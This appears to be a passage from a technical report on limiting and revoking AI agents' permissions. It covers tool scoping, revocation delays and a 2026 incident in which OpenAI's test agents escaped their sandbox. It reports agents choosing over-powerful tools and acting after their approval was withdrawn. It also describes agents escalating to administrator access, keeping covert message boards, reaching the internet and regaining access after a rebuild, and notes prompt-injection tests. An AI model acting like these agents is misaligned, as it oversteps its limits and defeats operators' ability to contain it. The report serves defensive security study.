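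Noyan's classifier learned from labels that stated what each task needed. Most organisations have no such labels, and their logs show only what an agent used. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, instead take a tool away in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and see whether the agent can still finish. They define how necessary a tool is for a task as a difference:

necessity = chance of success with the tool − chance of success without it

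The other available tools stay the same whether or not the tool being tested is included. In one example, an operations assistant with 47 tools has to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.05 without the tool for reading cloud files, but hardly changed without the command-line tool, because the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage instead. The agent had used the command line in 31% of its runs, so a role limited to the tools in its usage logs would have kept the command-line tool, along with the power to run arbitrary commands.

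Testing every combination of tools would take far too long, so PRISM runs 512 sandbox trials for each benchmark and trains a model to predict the results of the rest. It then groups similar tasks into an average of 6.7 roles and trains a router to choose a role from the task description. The router chose correctly 94.6% of the time. When the choice between two roles is unclear, the agent gets only the tools common to both, and the user has to approve the others, which happened in 6.8% of sessions. Because each role covers a kind of task, its permissions will often be looser than those made for a single request, but an administrator has only about seven roles to review.

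Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three public benchmarks and compared it with seven alternatives. FullAccess leaves every tool on. RoleMiner and GNRM build roles from records of past calls. A method based on the ToolEmu benchmark switches off tools it identifies as risky. GuardAgent checks actions as they happen, and CaMeL limits what untrusted data can trigger. Progent enforces written policies, and Luo and colleagues wrote the policies for this test.

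| Method | Tasks completed | Average tools available | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullAccess | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| RoleMiner | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| GNRM | 67.8% | 19.0 | 61.7% |
| ToolEmu | 70.9% | 17.4 | 44.9% |
| GuardAgent | 75.8% | 16.1 | 39.2% |
| CaMeL | 77.1% | 15.3 | 36.5% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

PRISM's headline result is a 78.3% reduction in the number of tools, from 45.7 to 9.9, where a calendar reader counts as much as a payment tool. The same agents had a success rate of 78.2% with the reduced set and 79.4% with every tool, a difference small enough to be chance.

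Blast radius is the calculated share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after gaining control through one of the agent's tools. The calculation starts from the worst-case tool and follows every connection by which one tool's output could feed another. The attacker can reach 100% of high-risk tools when every tool is available, and 15.9% under a PRISM role. The measure ignores how much harm each tool could do. It also relies on the map of connections, which Luo and colleagues checked against 200 real cases. The map included 93.8% of what an attacker could actually reach, and what it missed involved credentials that tools had passed on in ordinary sentences.

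Their injection test is more direct evidence. They ran 486 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, in which text that the agent reads is meant to redirect it. With full access, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases. Progent reduced this to 20.5% and PRISM to 6.1%. Most of PRISM's remaining failures came from tasks that needed write permission, and a per-task scope can't remove a permission that the task requires.

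The comparison probably favors PRISM somewhat. PRISM learned from sandbox runs on the same benchmarks that Luo and colleagues used to measure it, while Progent depended on policies written by a rival team. Counting tools also understates the protection CaMeL provides, because CaMeL can leave a tool available and still prevent untrusted data from triggering it. PRISM's predictions of whether a task would succeed were 88.7% accurate when one or two tools were missing, but only 81.4% accurate when most were, as in its finished roles, which keep only about a fifth of the tools. The agents ran on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may be better at finishing a job with fewer tools and at misusing the ones they have.

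### Agents that choose more power than they need

When a grant is wider than the task, the outcome depends on which permitted tool the agent chooses. For *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios, each with six simulated tools. Any one of the tools could do the job, but three had needlessly broad powers. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by overwriting the database directly. Of the 11 agents tested, 6 over-reached in more than 30% of cases.

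The 30% figure mostly measures how agents react to failure, because few of them chose a powerful tool first. In the test, each ordinary tool failed the first time the agent called it, with a temporary error that had nothing to do with permissions. Yang and colleagues counted an agent as over-reaching if it used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried. GPT-5.2 did this in 53 scenarios. It chose the powerful tool first in 5 of them, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Rates of over-reaching ranged from under 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

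The figure is too low in another respect, because it leaves out agents that try each of the three ordinary tools once and then use a powerful one, even though a second attempt with any ordinary tool would have worked. When Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa repeated the scenarios with Mauro Vallati in October 2026, Kimi K2.5 over-reached in 18.0% of scenarios by the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

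Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce over-reaching. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, its refusals of harmful requests rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its rate of over-reaching also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's over-reaching to 27.0% of scenarios, but that is still too high for operators to rely on this training alone.

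### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues respond to this finding by charging agents for access. Under their proposal, elastic least privilege, an agent permanently holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more, up to a limit its owner sets, and pays by the minute from a budget that slowly refills. The agent can see the prices, return permissions early to save money, and choose a cheaper tool. A separate issuer enforces the limits whatever the agent does.

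The price depends on three things:

cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

Here w is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. It is 1.5 when the session has one of these three properties and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

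In the broken-build example, the agent's baseline already includes reading public issues, which counts as untrusted input, so borrowing permission to read the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds an outside channel, which raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 3, so the two permissions together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, the agent investigates first, borrows write access for six minutes and then returns everything, at a total cost of 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units.

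In another simulated task, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to private repositories one at a time, and each request uses more of its budget than the last. After eight, it doesn't have enough left for a ninth. Its owner then sees a single request for 22 more repositories, during a task that was supposed to summarise issues. When the budget runs out, the issuer takes back access to all eight. The rule against the forbidden combination, not the budget, prevents the agent from publishing the code.

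Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, so the simulation isn't evidence that it works. They also acknowledge that a budget limits how much access an agent has and for how long, but a leak may take only seconds. They would block the agent from taking irreversible actions or require approval each time. An attacker could also use up the budget so that the agent can't do its real work.

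The proposal also assumes that agents respond to prices, which the October experiment tested in part. Each tool was given a label showing its privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10. With these labels, over-reaching on Qwen3.5-397B fell from 38.4% to 19.1% by Yang and colleagues' measure. But on most models, the agents had mostly just postponed it. In a scenario about publishing an article, the agent without labels tried one ordinary tool and then a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools and then used the same powerful one.

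Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry before escalating worked better. In the article scenario, the agent repeated its first call and succeeded. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without using a powerful tool, compared with 18.8% when it had neither. This was one of the better results. Even with the best combination, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of scenarios without using a powerful tool.

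The agents could ignore the labels without penalty because no budget was enforced, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to an enforced one. An agent's restraint can also be unstable. When the experimenters added typical response times to the tool descriptions instead of privilege levels, DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of over-reaching rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. Leaving a powerful tool out of the grant when the task doesn't need it is much more dependable than labelling it.

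### Too narrow or too wide

Critics of per-task grants can reasonably say that software will sometimes set the scope too narrowly, which makes tasks fail, and sometimes too widely, which gives little protection. Noyan's results show how these two mistakes trade off.

| Model and setting | Tasks lacking a needed permission | Average weight of unneeded permissions, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, strictest | 27% | 0.42 |
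| RoBERTa-large, recommended | 21% | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-large, loosest | 16% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 22% | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, main comparison | 11% | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 10% | 2.88 |

The worry about scopes that are too wide seems the weaker of the two. An agent limited only by its department's ceiling holds permissions weighing 22.35 points on average, and a rough subtraction suggests that about 17 of those points come from permissions its task doesn't need. Even the loosest setting in the table leaves only about a sixth of that excess. But an average can hide a serious case, since one unnecessary permission to read the database on a single task could be enough for a leak.

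The worry that scopes will be too narrow is harder to answer. At Noyan's recommended setting, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day would lack a permission it needed on about 210 of them. If a person has to approve every addition, they may soon approve almost anything. One vendor's 93% approval rate suggests this could happen. An agent can also rarely over-reach and still fail most of its tasks. In the October experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely over-reached, but it completed only 19.9% of scenarios in the ordinary condition because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the error.

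PRISM's results are more encouraging. It removed most of the tools, and the success rate fell by only 1.2 percentage points. When Luo and colleagues accepted more predicted failures, the success rate fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, while the blast radius fell much further, from 21.8% to 14.2%. The results were worst on ToolEmu, the benchmark with the most tools, where 71.3% of tasks were completed and the blast radius was 23.6%. PRISM had learned from tasks in the same benchmarks it was tested on, however, and Luo and colleagues expect more failures and more requests for approval when new kinds of task appear.

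Operators can avoid some of the damage from narrow scopes. They can first run a classifier in observation mode, where it logs what it would have withheld but blocks nothing. The system can also start with a narrow grant and extend it as the work becomes clearer, as in the elastic proposal. Microsoft similarly suggests separate roles for gathering evidence and making changes, with extra approval for actions such as deletion. These measures work best when somebody can supply a missing permission within minutes. If a job runs unattended overnight, with errors at the rates Noyan measured, an organisation would probably have to accept a wider grant or some unfinished work.

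### A permanent identity or a new one for each task

Two of the main sources of guidance seem to conflict on what permissions should attach to. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a stable identity with a named owner, and granting temporary extra permissions for a particular workflow. It advises against creating a new identity for every task. Bengio and colleagues tell developers to scope permissions to the current task "rather than to a persistent agent identity".

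These positions are mostly compatible. The Singapore text is about where permissions belong, and its next principle is that agents should have unique, verifiable identifiers so that investigators can establish which agent did what and on whose behalf. Microsoft wants the additional permissions to end with the workflow. An organisation can follow both by granting temporary permissions to an agent that has a permanent identifier.

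Guidance differs on what access an agent should keep between tasks. Microsoft leaves the agent a minimal baseline role, while a strict reading of the Singapore principle would leave it nothing. The difference hardly matters if the baseline covers only public information, but if it includes read-only access to customer files, a hijacked agent can read them at any time.

Bengio and colleagues note that some systems create, copy and destroy agents too quickly for permanent credentials to work. Noyan would go further and create an agent with exactly the credentials it needs for one task, then remove it. Such an agent hardly needs an identity that outlives the task, but its logs must still record which system launched it and for whom. A permanent identity for the parent system, plus a number for each run, would probably be enough.

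Microsoft lists both temporary role activation and short-lived tokens as ways of granting extra access, but they behave differently when one agent does several tasks at once. Suppose the coding agent is repairing the build in one run and summarising strangers' comments in another. If the operator activates a role with write access on the identity both runs share, the run reading untrusted comments gains write access too. If that run misbehaves, deactivating the role also interrupts the repair.

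In one design, each run gets its own token, which names both the agent and the task and carries only that task's permissions. The operator can then revoke one token to stop one task, or disable the agent's identity to stop all of its tasks.

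## Ending a grant: expiry, revocation and delegated authority

When an operator revokes the token for one run of an agent, the token keeps working until the revocation reaches the services that accept it. This can take seconds or hours, depending on how those services check tokens.

### Two ways to check a token

Many services issue tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one program limited access to another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two token designs. A self-contained token carries everything a service needs to check it, typically including its permissions, its expiry time and the issuer's signature, so the service can check it without contacting any other system. The other kind of token refers to a record that the issuer keeps, and the service has to query the issuer for that record.

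Engineers call this second check introspection. The service sends the token to the issuer, which replies whether it is active and, if so, usually includes details such as its permissions. Asking on every call adds traffic, so a service may store the reply for a while. Richer (2015) points out in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* that a revoked token can still work while the service relies on a stored reply.

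Suppose a coding agent receives a 60-minute token at 10:00 and the operator revokes it at 10:12. A service that checks tokens locally sees a good signature and an expiry time of 11:00, so it accepts the token for another 48 minutes. A service that consults the issuer and stores replies for 30 seconds may have asked just before the revocation, in which case it accepts the token until about 10:12:30. In general:

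remaining access, checked locally = token lifetime − token age at revocation

remaining access, checked with the issuer ≤ storage time of a reply

An agent making one call a second could make 2,880 more calls in the first case and about 30 in the second.

The full exposure window is longer, because the operator also has to find the right token and send the request. If nine services check tokens with the issuer and a tenth checks them locally, the window is still at least 48 minutes. Lodderstedt and colleagues add that notice of a revocation may reach some servers before others.

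Consulting the issuer also makes it a shared dependency. If it goes down, services must either turn away callers or accept tokens they can't check. Short-lived tokens are a compromise, since a five-minute token checked locally leaves at most five minutes of access. The agent gets replacements by showing the issuer a longer-lived credential called a refresh token, so the operator must also revoke the refresh token to stop the agent from getting another access token.

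The OAuth revocation procedure was designed for users who log out or uninstall an app. Only the program that received a token can use it to ask the issuer to cancel that token. This is little help when that program is the one misbehaving, so an incident team needs the issuer's own administrative controls. Lodderstedt and colleagues say they didn't intend the procedure as a defence against token theft. *Global Token Revocation*, a draft standard (Parecki, 2026), proposes letting a security tool ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens. That would stop an agent working under the user's account, along with every other program that relies on that user's tokens from the same issuer.

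### Revoking the sessions of a shared AWS role

On AWS, the operator can change what existing credentials allow before they expire, because AWS evaluates a session's permissions at every request. A role session lasts an hour by default, but customers can extend it to 12 hours.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how an operator can revoke a role's active sessions from the role's page. AWS then attaches a policy to the role that denies every action to any session started before a cutoff time. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds ahead, because the policy takes time to spread and a program might renew its session in the meantime. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, policy changes may need a few minutes to take effect, so the delay can be longer than 30 seconds.

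Suppose a ticket-sorting agent, a nightly sales report and a program that sends invoices all run under one role. The agent starts closing tickets it shouldn't, and the operator revokes the role's sessions. The revocation policy distinguishes sessions only by start time, so the report and the invoices stop as well. AWS asks the operator to confirm and warns that people using the role may lose unsaved work.

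The agent may regain access before the other programs do. The policy doesn't apply to sessions that start after the cutoff, so if the agent's host requests new credentials automatically, the agent could be running again within a minute or so. If the sales report uses AWS's command-line tool, which stores credentials until they expire, it may keep failing until somebody clears the stored copy. To keep the agent out, the operator must also change the permissions, for example by barring the agent's host from using the role.

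An operator can block one session without blocking the rest of the role, but only by using labels set when the session started. One label is the session's name. If a session is named "ticket-agent-run-4417", the operator can deny that run alone or every run whose name begins with "ticket-agent". If all three programs call their sessions "worker", the operator can't use the name to tell them apart. The other label is the source identity, which records who or what started the session. It stays the same when the agent uses one role to take on another, even though the session's name can change. A company-wide policy that denies that source identity can therefore block the agent in each role it takes on.

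### When an approval lapses before the change

A credential can remain valid after the approval for a particular action has ended. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an approval to deploy some software and prepares the deployment. Somebody revokes the approval before the agent sends the request. The deployment service confirms that the software hasn't changed and deploys it, although no approval is in force.

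Santos-Grueiro collected 17 fixed security flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all involving approvals that didn't cover what the agent then did. In five of them, something had changed since the approval. In one OpenClaw flaw, the agent could run a script that had been rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, the approval had never covered everything the agent executed, for example because the approval screen left out part of a command. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common the problem is across products.

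The proposed remedy is commit-time authorization, which requires a service to have one complete and current justification for the exact change at the moment it makes that change permanent. The approval must still be in force, and the facts it relied on, such as the version of a ticket, must still hold. Any prerequisite steps must be finished. The request must match the approved action, including its target and content. The route must also still be open, so a request from a cancelled branch of the work fails.

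All of this must come from a single justification. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a ticket. Someone edits the ticket, creating version 8, and a manager issues approval 4 for that version but then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still in force, and approval 4 names the current version. A service that checked those two facts separately would allow the change, even though no approval in force covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed cases. But if two complete approvals cover the same change, withdrawing one doesn't block the change.

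The service also has to check the approval and write in one indivisible operation, such as a database transaction, because the approval could otherwise lapse between the two steps. In one experiment where the approvals and the tickets belonged to separate services, rereading both just before the write caught approvals that someone had already withdrawn, but missed every one withdrawn after the rereading.

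### Reservations across two services

A ticket service can lock its own records during a write, but it can't stop another service from withdrawing an approval. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service therefore issues a reservation, a grant for one exact change to one version of the ticket. The reservation expires soon and can be used only once. The ticket service uses it up in the same operation as the write.

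This brings back a small exposure window, because the reservation can outlive the approval behind it. In a test on a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that was due to expire at time 12. The approval was revoked at time 11, but the reservation still worked until time 12, and the ticket service refused it at time 13. The reservation allows only one change, though, while a revoked session token might allow thousands. Closing the gap entirely would require reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a write that both services complete together.

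A shorter reservation reduces the window but may expire before a legitimate request arrives. On cloud machines in one zone, with 16 workers writing to different records, about 96% of writes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and almost all within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 workers competed for the same record, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version specified in the other workers' reservations. Nobody has yet tested the design across distant data centres or during an outage of the approval service.

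### What agents did when nobody told them

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice a lost approval themselves. The 18 tasks involved lasting changes to services such as a ticket system, and the instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each run, the experimenters withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. There were three setups: the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. Each of five models ran every task with two such changes to the approval or its conditions in each setup, which makes 36 runs per model in each setup.

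These are the runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized change, on services that didn't recheck authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

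Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's filter for cybersecurity requests refused the others.

The column without a signal makes the agents look worse than they were, because it counts every completed task as unauthorized, even when the agent had no way to find out that the approval had been withdrawn. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the agent could have found out with its ordinary tools, for instance by reading the ticket again. GPT-5.6 Sol still made the unauthorized change in 8 of those 14 runs, and Gemma did in 13.

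A status tool helps only if the agent uses it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12 and Qwen in none. Notices worked much better, but they have to arrive before the agent sends the final write. In 12 of the 15 runs where Qwen failed despite a notice, it had sent the final write together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it.

Some frameworks give the model no chance to react to a change before a call runs. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person to approve a call and then run it without checking the approval again. In tests that changed the approval or the ticket during that pause, LangChain carried out all 28 waiting writes. A more careful model could not have stopped them, because the model had no turn between the change and the write.

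Benchmarks can miss such failures. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and revoked the permission just before the first change to an account. Four of the five models still made the change every time, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

A coding experiment had agents fix a bug, test the fix and publish it. The experimenters silently revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. When the release service didn't recheck the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to production in all 12 runs. Their code passed its tests, but none of them checked the approval's status before publishing.

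When the service did recheck, it refused all 12 attempts. The agents then published to staging, a trial environment, in 11 runs and stopped in the other. The release instructions named staging as the fallback, and staging had its own approval, so the agents weren't evading the refusal. But if an operator revoked production access because an agent was misbehaving, the agent could still publish to staging.

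The recheck also prevented every unauthorized change in the 18 service tasks, but this result was almost guaranteed because the experimenters judged the changes by the same rule that the service enforced. The protection depends on the operator listing every fact that matters and leaving no other route to the data.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

An agent that gives part of a job to a sub-agent has to give it some authority. In the invoice example, the payment went through partly because the agent hadn't passed on the read-only limit. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way for an agent to pass on less authority than it has. The agent sends its token to the issuer and asks for a new one, specifying the service and permissions it should cover. The new token can be much narrower and shorter-lived than the first, and in one example it lasts a minute.

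A careless request can still produce a broad token, because every permission in it applies at every service it names. If a sub-agent needs to read invoices and write to tickets, one token covering both jobs would also let it write to invoices. Using a separate token for each job avoids this. The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the parent's, so the issuer has to refuse requests that exceed the parent's authority.

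The new token can also record who is acting for whom. Suppose Dana asks an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, to handle a ticket, and the orchestrator passes the work to a sub-agent. The token names Dana as the person the work is for and the sub-agent as the current actor, with the orchestrator nested inside as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, as distinct from impersonation, in which the token identifies only Dana to the service.

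The chain helps investigators more than it helps an operator trying to block an agent. Services must base access decisions on the current actor and the token's main contents, and treat earlier actors as information only. So if the operator tells the ticket service to refuse the orchestrator, the service will still accept the sub-agent's token, even though that token names the orchestrator. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that systems record delegation relationships inconsistently, which makes the chain harder to follow across companies' logs.

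Revoking the orchestrator's token may not stop the sub-agent either. According to Jones and colleagues, the exchange happens once and doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. An issuer may also revoke the tokens it derived from a revoked token, but the standard doesn't require it.

For example, the orchestrator receives a 60-minute token at 10:00, and at 10:10 the issuer exchanges it for a new 60-minute token for the sub-agent. The operator revokes the orchestrator's token at 10:12. A service that checks tokens locally will accept the sub-agent's token until 11:10, which is 58 minutes after the revocation and 10 minutes after the orchestrator's token would have expired. The issuer could have set the second token to expire with the first. In some cases the issuer may also give the sub-agent a refresh token, which could let the sub-agent continue for much longer.

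To stop an orchestrator and its sub-agent at once, the issuer has to record which tokens came from which and revoke all the related ones, and services have to check with the issuer whether a token is still valid. An operator won't always want to stop both. If a sub-agent is halfway through moving customer records to a new database, it may be safer to stop the orchestrator from assigning more work and let the sub-agent finish.

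Surapani and colleagues note that delegation doesn't always form a simple chain, because branches can split and merge. A sub-agent that works for two orchestrators needs a separate token for each. Otherwise, the operator can't withdraw one orchestrator's authority without interrupting the other's work.

### What revocation leaves behind

Revocation stops future requests but does not undo completed ones, so someone has to reverse the 12 production releases from the coding experiment separately. Reversing code is fairly easy because the earlier version still exists. But a customer who has received an email keeps it, and a payment may be impossible to recover.

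Copied secrets also keep working after a grant is revoked. If the coding agent read a database password from a settings file at 10:05, revoking its token at 10:12 doesn't change the password, so anyone with a copy can still log in from any machine. The agent may also have created a permanent key or a new account while it had access, and revoking the sessions of its AWS role would affect neither.

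Similarly, Jones and colleagues warn that if an issuer doesn't check who is asking for an exchange, anyone who holds a stolen token can trade it for others. Revoking the original may not stop the new tokens from working.

The operator therefore has to identify and replace every secret the agent could read or create before its access ended, including those nobody has seen it use. Every legitimate program that uses the database password then needs the new one before the old one stops being accepted, or that program will stop working too.

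## One credential and one package service shared by many workloads: OpenAI, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests left their test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents and many other research workloads used the same package service and logged in to it with the same credential, which affected how OpenAI could stop the agents.

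Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026. Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, also carried out an outside inquiry. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and they did not examine OpenAI's response or check its technical report. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what it decided in June and how it contained the agents after 19 July.

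### Why so many workloads needed the service

OpenAI trained and tested models in a research environment that gave each run its own container, an isolated space with its own files and programs. An agent in a container could use a command line and write Python, and it often needed to install software libraries. Some workloads had limited web browsing, and others were supposed to have no internet access.

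Libraries normally come from public registries on the internet. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, between those registries and the containers. Artifactory fetched packages from the registries, and the containers downloaded them from Artifactory. OpenAI says it used this arrangement because it reduced the containers' direct contact with the internet and made the environment more reliable.

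The first reason is a good one, because if 1,000 containers each needed packages from five registries, the firewall would have to allow 5,000 connections to the internet. With Artifactory in between, it has to allow only five. But every container must then be able to reach Artifactory, which can reach the internet. A container with no internet access of its own can therefore still reach the internet if it can make Artifactory fetch something other than a package. Like Hardy's compiler, Artifactory would then be using its own authority for a caller that lacks it.

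Agents first succeeded at this on 26 May. The containers had no direct route to the internet, so a review of their own connections would not have revealed the danger. OpenAI concluded afterwards that blocking direct access was not enough when shared services could offer "transitive paths outside the intended environment".

### One credential, and notes left among the packages

OpenAI gave many workloads the same Artifactory credential. It says this was by design but doesn't explain why. The most likely reason seems to be convenience. Runs start and end constantly, and putting one credential in the standard setup avoids issuing and withdrawing thousands. Sharing can also look harmless when an account exists only to download common libraries, because separate accounts would all have the same permissions.

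OpenAI's timeline calls the credential a "reader" credential, but agents also used it to write files. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its training task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own, so runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages through the package service. The agents did not exploit a security flaw to do this. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) concludes that agents can use even a leftover upload credential as shared memory.

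Separate identities would have helped less here than removing permission to write. Runs with separate accounts could still have left the same notes, as long as each account could write where the others could read. With read-only access, the runs couldn't have started this first board, even with one shared account.

Separate accounts would mainly have made the notes easier to trace. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. With one account per run, that team could have searched the logs for every other run that had written a file. With the shared account, it might have had only network addresses to identify those runs.

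### 27 June: an alert, and advice to carry on

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. On 26 June, agents taking the test used a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into administrator access, and created two administrator accounts for themselves. Giving each run its own credential would probably not have prevented this, because the flaw was in how Artifactory issued tokens, and an agent could presumably have exploited it from any valid account.

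The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a search for services listening on other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The number of workloads that needed Artifactory probably doesn't explain this advice. OpenAI doesn't say that responders held back for that reason, and the advice concerned the evaluation run, which presumably no other work depended on. If the run had been stopped, OpenAI would have lost some test results, but the package service would have stayed available to everyone else. The shared credential wasn't an obstacle either, since responders had already identified the evaluation responsible. They may have thought that odd network activity was normal in a test of hacking ability, but that is also a guess.

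Stopping the run would have helped but wouldn't have ended the agents' access. The administrator accounts and the message board would have remained, and agents had begun to use the board to share a method of reaching the internet through Artifactory. An agent in a later run could have read the board and continued from there. A full response also required somebody to delete the accounts, fix the flaw and clear the board.

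If each workload had used its own identity, responders could have blocked the ExploitGym runs at the package service without cutting off other workloads. This would have worked only against agents that used their assigned accounts, because an agent that had learned the login details of an administrator account could have used those instead.

### The outage and the rebuild, 4 to 6 July

The agents kept their administrator access for more than a week, until their heavy use made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. The outage affected every workload that needed to install packages from it, whether or not its own agents had done anything wrong.

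Separate accounts could have helped with the overload, because OpenAI could then have limited each run's requests without slowing down everyone else. By July, though, the agents could act as administrators, so they might have been able to remove the limit.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. Later that day they took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

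By this point, OpenAI would have had to shut down Artifactory however it had divided the workloads' credentials. An administrator can change the packages that other programs install, so nobody could trust the packages on the service. The decision may have been easier than a week earlier, because the outage had already interrupted the work that depended on the service.

A rebuilt Artifactory went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after responders had opened the incident. (OpenAI's shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions the rebuild under 8 July in its timeline, but the technical report gives the exact time.) The team had blocked the functions that contained the known flaw, restricted the kinds of request agents could make, and removed the shared credential from new workloads. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed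 cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The quick return suggests that other work needed the service, although engineers usually try to restore any broken service quickly.

The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed or why it mattered. But another team had seen an agent using it in May, and the on-call staff had learned of it on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts both occasions among the warnings OpenAI missed or didn't act on. Responders who knew about the board would have had reason to check whether agents could build another on the new server.

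Erasing the board also didn't remove what the models had learned. An internal research model responsible for most of the later activity had been in training while agents had the board and unintended internet access. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that agents had earned rewards for probing their surroundings, and that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the model. The next agents therefore started on the new server with a tendency to look for such routes.

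### Access regained on 8 July

The repairs worked at first. On 6 July, the rebuilt Artifactory rejected three requests for outside addresses. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the new service had gone online, an agent reached the public internet again. Agents had a new message board by 16:01 the same day.

OpenAI says an agent created the new board with requests that carried no login, so the old shared credential played no part. OpenAI had taken that credential away from new workloads, but the rebuilt service accepted at least some requests from callers who didn't identify themselves. On 9 July, it also issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. For an operator who wants to cut off one agent, accepting requests without a login is worse than sharing a credential, because there is nothing to revoke.

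If Artifactory had required an individual login for every request, anonymous callers could not have created the board, and the logs would have recorded who was using it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's experiments from 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them joined the board. With an account for each agent, responders could have stopped those 1,200 and let the rest finish, but the agents had no individual accounts, so stopping the whole evaluation was more practical.

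Individual logins, however, might not have kept the agents off the internet. The agents got out through a separate flaw in Artifactory that its maker did not yet know about, and an agent with its own valid account might also have been able to exploit it. Removing write permission would not necessarily have closed this route either, because the service was designed to fetch packages from outside.

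Patching has a similar limit. According to JFrog, OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". JFrog doesn't identify that event, and it has an interest in showing that its fixes arrive quickly. OpenAI says that within two days of the rebuild, the agents got back on the internet through a flaw the company hadn't yet reported. More flaws have turned up since. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cited reports that attackers were exploiting another flaw in Artifactory. The advisory doesn't connect those attacks with OpenAI.

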